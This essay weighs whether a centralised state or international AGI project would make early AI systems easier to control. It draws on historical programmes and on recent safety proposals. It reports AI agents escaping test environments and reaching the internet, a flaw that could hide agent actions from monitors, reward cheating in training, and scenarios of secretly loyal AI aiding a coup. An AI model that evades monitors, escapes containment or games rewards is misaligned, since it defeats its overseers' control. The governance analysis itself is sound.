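The US Navy's reactor programme is an encouraging example. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, at the height of the Cold War. The Navy says its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than 30 years while also holding a post at the Atomic Energy Commission, and he personally interviewed officers who wanted to serve on nuclear ships. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him. The same organisation was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it couldn't pass its mistakes to another.

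Safety was also part of the Navy's mission, because crews slept near the reactor and ports might have refused the ships after an accident. But the Navy did not at first take the same care with the rest of the submarine. The *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a piping failure, and the crew could not restart its reactor in time to save it. The Navy then introduced a strict certification scheme for submarine hulls and piping. The Soviet navy, in the same arms race, had a much worse reactor safety record. It hurried its nuclear submarines into service and had several reactor accidents, including one aboard the K-19 in 1961 that killed eight sailors within weeks.

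The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a state can behave when it has something to hide. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning such weapons but secretly kept working on them. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. A former senior official of the programme later said that workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift had started production without replacing it, but his account is unconfirmed. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

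The missing filter was a simple oversight, like the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. But the Soviet programme broke a treaty, so admitting an accident would have exposed the programme itself. An American AI project would have to answer to courts, journalists and an elected Congress, unless classification kept the facts from them.

An AI project may find the Navy's record with reactors hard to repeat. Navy engineers, like Fermi with his pile, could calculate how a reactor would behave, and crews could practise on similar designs for years. AI developers replace their leading models every few months and still can't fully explain how they work. An AI project could adopt the Navy's long tenures, independent inspectors and demanding training, but these wouldn't give it the same understanding of its machines. Both programmes are also well known because they turned out unusually well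 or badly, so they are weak evidence of how an average state programme performs. Ord advises treating the bomb as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and that advice applies to these programmes too.

### Bad news in a secret project

Groves's rule that people should know only what their own jobs required could keep safety information from those who needed it. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled visiting the project's uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge. The Army had not told the staff there that the uranium solution they were storing could start a chain reaction if they put too much in one place. Feynman had instructions to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the danger arose. The officers relented. An outside laboratory had noticed the danger and had enough influence to break the rule.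 A safety researcher in an AI project would need similar authority to see other teams' test results.

Secrecy can also turn disagreement into a security matter. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, security officers accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Agents followed Leo Szilard, the physicist who had done most to get the programme started. In July 1945 he and dozens of colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. General Groves delayed the petition so that it never reached President Truman. In 1954 Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb.

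These disputes were mostly about whether and how to use a weapon, and partly about technical safety. They still affect what a safety researcher would expect to happen after raising an unwelcome concern. Private developers also have secrets and can fire people who reveal them, but an employee can usually resign and criticise the company in public. Someone who disclosed classified test results from a state project could go to prison.

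### Military attitudes to risk

A military project would bring its own standards for how much danger to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that these standards used to be demanding, and that claims of an AI arms race with China are eroding them. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr suggested that the yearly risk of death to any person from nuclear power should be at most about 1 in 10,000.

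Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On a societal scale, one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. On an individual scale, the year-long disability is worse, because each further day harms the same person more than the last. He thought democratic governments combined the two scales, while autocracies and military organisations relied too heavily on the societal one to preserve themselves. The leaders of a military AI project might therefore accept a considerable danger to the public if they thought it would prevent a national defeat that would do more harm.

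Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable before engineers test a system. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, should then show that the system stays within that limit in a particular use. They think AI companies have weakened this method by using it to support vague claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability. The strictest engineering standard they describe allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

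They fear that the Pentagon is adopting the companies' looser methods. Its Task Force Lima, which studied military uses of generative AI, relied on general tests of what models could do. The Pentagon then set up a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and published few details about how the unit would test systems. Commercial secrecy and military classification make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

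Khlaaf and Myers West blame private developers and AI safety organisations more than the military, so their argument doesn't favour private development. A state project that kept the older military standards might be stricter than any company. But a project that merged the companies would depend on their researchers, and a government in a hurry might let those researchers keep their methods. The paper is more useful for assessing targeting systems than control over early AI systems, because it treats the idea of models acting on their own as speculative. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made that position harder to defend.

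### A project with no customers

A state can reply that a centralised project would have no customers, investors or domestic competitors to worry about if it stopped. It could therefore set a single threshold for pausing and halt for years, whereas the companies paused for weeks in 2026.

Governments have stopped secret weapons programmes before. In November 1969 President Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that a CIA scientist had kept a small supply of shellfish toxin despite the order. Still, no private company could have made a comparable decision for the whole country.

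Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military value, which made them easier to give up than a technology that officials believed would decide the balance of power. A state project must also satisfy its funders, even though they are not customers. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war production, warned Roosevelt that the bomb project would face relentless investigation if it failed after costing so much. The managers of an AI project that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars would find it similarly hard to tell Congress that they had decided not to finish.

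A leader can order a halt only if someone tells them why it is needed. Truman knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project when he became president in April 1945, and received his first full briefing 13 days later, less than three months before the first test. By then, Groves and his colleagues had made most of the important choices.

### Seven proposed safety features

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, takes no position on whether a state project is a good idea, but describes how such a project could guard against these problems. It says there are four priorities but lists only three: find out how hard alignment is, stay able to abandon the race, and plan from the start for the world after AGI. It proposes seven features meant to serve those priorities.

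| Feature | How it would work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Passing information upwards | Teams report dangerous abilities through fast channels, and staff can dissent without reprisal | Leaders who act on bad news |
| Pausing | Staff or the president can stop training, and each new stage needs a safety case | Thresholds that leaders won't loosen under pressure |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or block large training runs and internal uses | Binding powers from Congress and independent members |
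| Audit and risk monitoring | One team examines the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Full access and protection from dismissal |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts separate from the builders track rivals and plan for crises | Officials who want accurate estimates |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an AI treaty | Money and, eventually, a willing rival |
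| Plan for automated research | The board limits AI systems' authority and how much they may speed up research | Leaders who accept slower progress |

Teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Reporting thresholds would be lower than pause thresholds to give leaders time to respond. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

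For disagreements, she recommends a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. The panelists would ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command, and a representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. Agencies have sometimes retaliated against dissenters despite rules forbidding it, so she also wants Congress to strengthen protection for whistleblowers, including contractors. These measures would address some of what happened to Szilard and Rotblat, provided that the project did not classify the complaint.

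Any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped immediately through a designated contact, so a worried junior researcher would not first have to persuade a manager who wanted to meet a deadline. The contact would avoid the model so that it couldn't talk them out of stopping the run. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, so a saboteur could delay the project only briefly. The lost time should be tolerable. If a project had 1,000 technical staff and each raised one false alarm every three years, it would have about one a day. If each alarm stopped training for an hour, the project would lose about 4% of its training time.

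The project would also pause at fixed checkpoints: before the first stage of training, after it, before any internal use, and before giving a model more access. At each one, the technical team would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that continuing was safe. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because inconclusive tests would stop the project. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably object to the board setting the acceptable level of risk as well as judging whether a model met it, and argue that elected representatives should set that level.

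Hastings-Woodhouse would limit how far AI systems could speed up research, since a project moving 30 times as fast might need 30 times as many hours of human review. She would also keep the people who estimate China's progress apart from those building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. This separation addresses the Manhattan Project's failure to find out early how far Germany had fallen behind. But it would help only if officials were willing to accept that the race was less close than they had told Congress.

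Several of the project's features, most clearly its board, depend on the caution they are supposed to produce. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission perhaps the closest model for the board's powers, but President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members in June 2025. In January, he had dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit government departments. A president who wanted faster progress could try to replace the AI project's board or auditors in the same way.

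The verification project depends least on the main project's leaders. It could start before a state project existed, work at a separate laboratory with looser security rules, and collaborate with other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal's estimate that engineers could, in about 18 months, build prototype chips that enforce agreed limits. The right to stop a training run for the first hour would also be fairly robust, because leaders would have to act deliberately to overrule it. Reporting and audits would at least create records that Congress could later demand.

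Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that developers can't yet make full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so following the rules would probably mean pausing. Congress would find it easier to accept a pause before the project began, when nobody had spent the money or claimed to be close to winning. Congress could also release the budget in stages, each after the board had approved the next training run. A president who replaced the board would still have to ask Congress for the money.

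## Whether the same benefits need a single state project

A state project might spend more on safety, guard its models better and take more time than private developers do now. But a government could also try to get these benefits from several developers by paying for safety research, setting security rules or limiting how fast they develop AI. A single project is worthwhile only if its benefits beyond those of such measures outweigh the dangers it creates.

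### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024) compares one project with several. It defines centralising as the US government merging the existing developers or shutting down all but the leading one, so that only one project does pre-training.

A single project would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also restrain competing projects, and teams inside a single project might still race each other. Competition sometimes improves safety. A company may look for faults in a rival's models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, or build a safer product if customers can tell the difference.

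A single state project might lengthen the American lead over China by pooling compute, or shorten it through bureaucracy and lost innovation. China might respond by centralising its own developers or blockading Taiwan. A government that had centralised to beat China would also find it harder to pause AI development.

Davidson and Hadshar are also unsure whether centralising would improve security. One project has fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. It could also be bigger than the developers it replaced combined. If a project with 1,000 staff replaced three laboratories with 100 each, spies would have more than three times as many people to approach. Davidson and Hadshar think centralising is more likely to protect model weights from ordinary thieves than from China, which is more skilled and would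 have a stronger motive.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its wrongdoing, and it would face little competitive pressure to sell its best models to anyone else. It would probably also be closer to the government than any one of several projects. Its designers could limit its power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians. But its leaders could drop such rules once they had enough power, so Davidson and Hadshar consider them weaker protection than real competitors.

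They conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be net bad because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

This verdict depends partly on how likely people are to stay in control of AI. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and say they might change their minds if several projects proved impossible to secure or regulation could not restrain racing. One commenter objected that it hardly matters who owns an AI if it obeys no one. Davidson and Hadshar's main reason for opposing centralisation matters much less to the narrower question of whether early systems would be controllable, and the effects of centralisation on racing and security remain uncertain.

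### Each project as another chance to fail

Another commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. Each additional project is another draw, so more projects mean more danger even if they don't race. The commenter thought a single misaligned system could be catastrophic because it is easier to kill or threaten people than to protect them, so an aligned system someone else had built three months earlier might not help much.

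Davidson replied that one responsible developer could also make all the others safer. It could share a reliable way to align AI, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes systems seek power, or show that careful development is commercially viable. The commenter estimated the chance that each would meaningfully change the risk, if it happened, at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively. But the commenter doubted that a company would give a valuable method to its competitors.

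Suppose each project has a 20% chance of building a misaligned system, independently of the others.

| Projects | Chance that at least one system is misaligned | Chance that every system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 74% | Less than 0.01% |

Fewer projects are safer if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but more projects are safer if one aligned system could expose or contain the rest.

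Real projects are less independent than the table assumes. Developers hire one another's staff and train models in similar ways, and in 2026 both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems during hacking tests. If all the projects shared exactly the same flaw, every figure in the table would be 20%.

A single project that trained six early systems one after another, each with an independent 20% chance of misalignment, would also have a 74% chance of building at least one misaligned system. The argument therefore supports building fewer new systems and inspecting each one properly, whoever builds them. The commenter wanted a project to use each aligned system for alignment research before risking a new one. A merged project could do that, but so could several developers if they needed a regulator's permission for each large training run.

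There is some evidence from 2026 that developers learn from one another's failures. Anthropic discovered its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed the July break-in. A secret project with no domestic competitors would have fewer chances to learn this way.

Davidson thought that, at the capability levels of the next few years, the benefit of one good developer outweighed the harm from a bad one. He thought this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. He later became more worried about racing between developers. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but that two were probably better than six, which would support merging some of the developers.

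The urn argument also applies to theft. If a spy has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project, but a 33% chance of stealing them from each of three projects, the chance of at least one theft rises from 50% to 70%. In reply, Davidson and Hadshar argued that each project only has to be secure enough, and expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and maybe the fifth. That may be optimistic, given how much Gladstone's experts thought even one such site would cost.

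### A project that is slower or easier to stop

Some commenters thought the most important effect of centralising would be to slow AI progress greatly. One cited nuclear fusion, saying that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, but that progress became very slow after supporters of one expensive design, the tokamak, won most of the government money. Others replied that fusion still needed better magnets and materials, and that the field may have centralised because the problem was so hard.

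If AI did slow down in this way, the extra time for safety research would come from the project being badly run. Davidson did not favour that kind of delay, because the bureaucracy that slows capability work also makes people worse at reducing risk. A slow American project would also lose some of its lead over China.

A single project might be easier to halt deliberately, since fewer people would have to agree, and Davidson and Hadshar accepted this point. But if the few people in charge wanted to continue, nobody else could choose differently.

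Another commenter recommended comparing a single project with several projects when they reach the same level of capability, rather than on the same date. A merged project may have better security in 2028 than private developers would, but if it builds an early system a year sooner, it has a year less to prepare.

### Control by the wrong people

A controllable system can still be dangerous if its operators want to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group could do this. Soldiers and officials might refuse an illegal order, but a head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI project could build systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to him or her. A few people could also keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a coup or design weapons.

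Forethought considers the risk serious with several companies and significantly higher with a single project. It advises governments to avoid centralising unless necessary to reduce other risks. Its scenarios involve AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military strategy, so most early systems would not be capable enough to carry them out. But an early system could do most of the work of building its successors, and a leader could order it to make those successors secretly loyal to him or her without any human researcher finding out.

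### Public money and security rules

A government could pay for safety research without building frontier models. It could buy chips and let outside researchers use them for the kind of experiments Hammond wanted a state project to run, which have no commercial value. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that works with companies on AI testing. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $132 billion today, more than 1,500 times that budget, so a government could greatly increase safety funding without a crash programme.

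However, public compute would not give researchers access to the most capable private models or change how companies divide their own compute. Congress could require companies to give approved researchers access or to reserve a minimum share of their compute for safety, but companies would have an incentive to count ordinary product work as safety. A state project's managers could reassign chips to safety work directly, if they wanted to.

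On security, IFP wants the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility, so that companies could copy a proven design. To match a state project, Congress would have to make the guidelines compulsory, because the least careful developer might otherwise ignore them. Davidson and Hadshar think companies would have a strong financial motive to meet even very high standards, though they admit that inspectors might struggle to check compliance.

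A rule could also require companies to keep each new model at a closed site until it passes certain tests, and the state could provide the site.

### Moving resources when research becomes automated

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP considers "pace" vague and proposes a more specific rule. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. A developer that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, to defences against misuse, or to products that use existing models.

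The last option makes the rule easier for companies to accept, because they could earn money from chips they were no longer using for risky research. A rule that covered every American developer would also keep a careful company from falling behind its American competitors. This would provide much of the time that a merged project could gain by ending domestic competition.

Setting the threshold is difficult. Statements from OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders suggest fully automated AI research by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's tests suggested that capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, but as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent measurements had shown no recent acceleration. A threshold based on how fast models improve might therefore take effect at different times depending on whose measurements the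 government used.

IFP's rule might also allow AI to improve much faster than it does today, which would still leave little time to study each early system unless the government set the threshold low. An American rule also wouldn't bind China. IFP wants tighter export controls to lengthen the American lead, and technology that would let each country check what the other's data centres were doing. A state project would also need both of these in order to slow down safely.

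The commenter who proposed the urn argument thought rules this detailed would amount to centralisation, because one body would decide who could train which models. Davidson replied that several organisations would still hold the technology. That matters for the concentration of power, but control of the AI systems depends more on somebody being able to refuse a dangerous training run.

The discussion also produced a compromise in which one project would do all the pre-training and safety tests, and more than five companies would adapt and sell its models. The project couldn't sell anything itself, which would limit its power, and no company could race to pre-train a larger model. But companies might still race in the later stages of training, which have become an important source of both new abilities and bad behaviour. For example, OpenAI's agents sometimes earned rewards in training for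 cheating.

### A project run by several countries

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a body modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential for making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train very large models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, much as the Manhattan Project hired DuPont.

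The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Each founder would store part of the encrypted model weights, and half of the compute would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

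These switches would make it easier to stop a dangerous system, because a single president who wanted to continue could not block the shutdown. They wouldn't stop a copy that had already escaped, and a government might use them as a threat in an unrelated dispute. Forethought admits that the United States might reject them, and suggests instead letting each founder destroy only its own chips.

The project's monopoly among its members would allow it to slow down, and Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. China could join as a non-founding member. If China stayed out, the project could face the same race with China as an American project would, with more countries to consult before each decision. More staff and sites in more countries would also give spies more opportunities.

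The proposal's writer tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, whereas Davidson and Hadshar, at the same organisation, lean against centralising. But the writer has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds a political reason for an international project. If AI improved fast enough, whoever built AGI first could become a de facto world government, and company boards are not designed to hold that kind of power. But according to the paper, a private company is the least likely to gain that power, because its own government could step in.

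### How private developers performed in 2026

After the August pause that Heath reported, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October.

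In the same month, outside evaluators described more weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

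Both pauses followed an incident, but Anthropic's delay to its next model did not. The companies have therefore shown that they will stop to fix a specific fault, but not that they would wait months or years for alignment research to catch up. No state project has faced that choice either.

The companies also began letting outsiders see more of their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is not enough, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which involved a model much earlier in development.

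Competition can encourage more safety. For example, Anthropic promised in September to admit evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI quickly made the same pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gives them less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

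Evaluators may not be independent enough to tell a company what it doesn't want to hear. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

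Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. A state project would need outside evaluators for the same reasons.

Six companies agreed to some of these practices in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. The one-page document calls for internal teams, outside auditors, internal controls on models and oversight by each company's board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord does not limit how fast companies may train new models.

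In early December 2026 it was too soon to judge the results. CNA reported that the companies had until 31 December to announce how they would monitor their models' alignment and stop them from getting into systems in unexpected ways. An independent committee of each company's board aims to review compliance by the end of January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. Davidson and Hadshar's case for several projects relies heavily on regulation to restrain racing, and the United States had little binding regulation of that kind by December 2026.

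### The argument over nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the country can't leave it to "oligarchs". He criticises a bill Anthropic supports because, in his account, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He argues that because the public can't see inside the companies, people can't tell whether such warnings are honest or a way to attract investors.

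These are reasons to distrust the companies' owners and want more public accountability, but they don't explain how government ownership would help operators understand, correct or stop a model. A nationalised company would start with the same researchers and unsolved technical problems, and could make its work even harder for the public to see.

Some proposals would change even less about how companies develop AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own a 50% stake in the large AI companies, and officials in the Trump administration have held preliminary talks about acquiring shares or sharing profits. A large stake might give the government a vote on safety decisions, but would also give it a financial reason to want the companies to grow quickly.

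Adam Thierer rejects all these ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" versions such as shares or profit-sharing. He argues that under both, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that this would harm competition, innovation and free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

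Thierer's main objection, that government ownership would slow innovation, also isn't about control. If it did slow innovation, people might have more time to study early systems, provided that developers abroad slowed down too. His warning that officials would decide which technical solutions to develop bears more directly on control, because a government that chose one approach to safety too early could leave better ones without money or staff.
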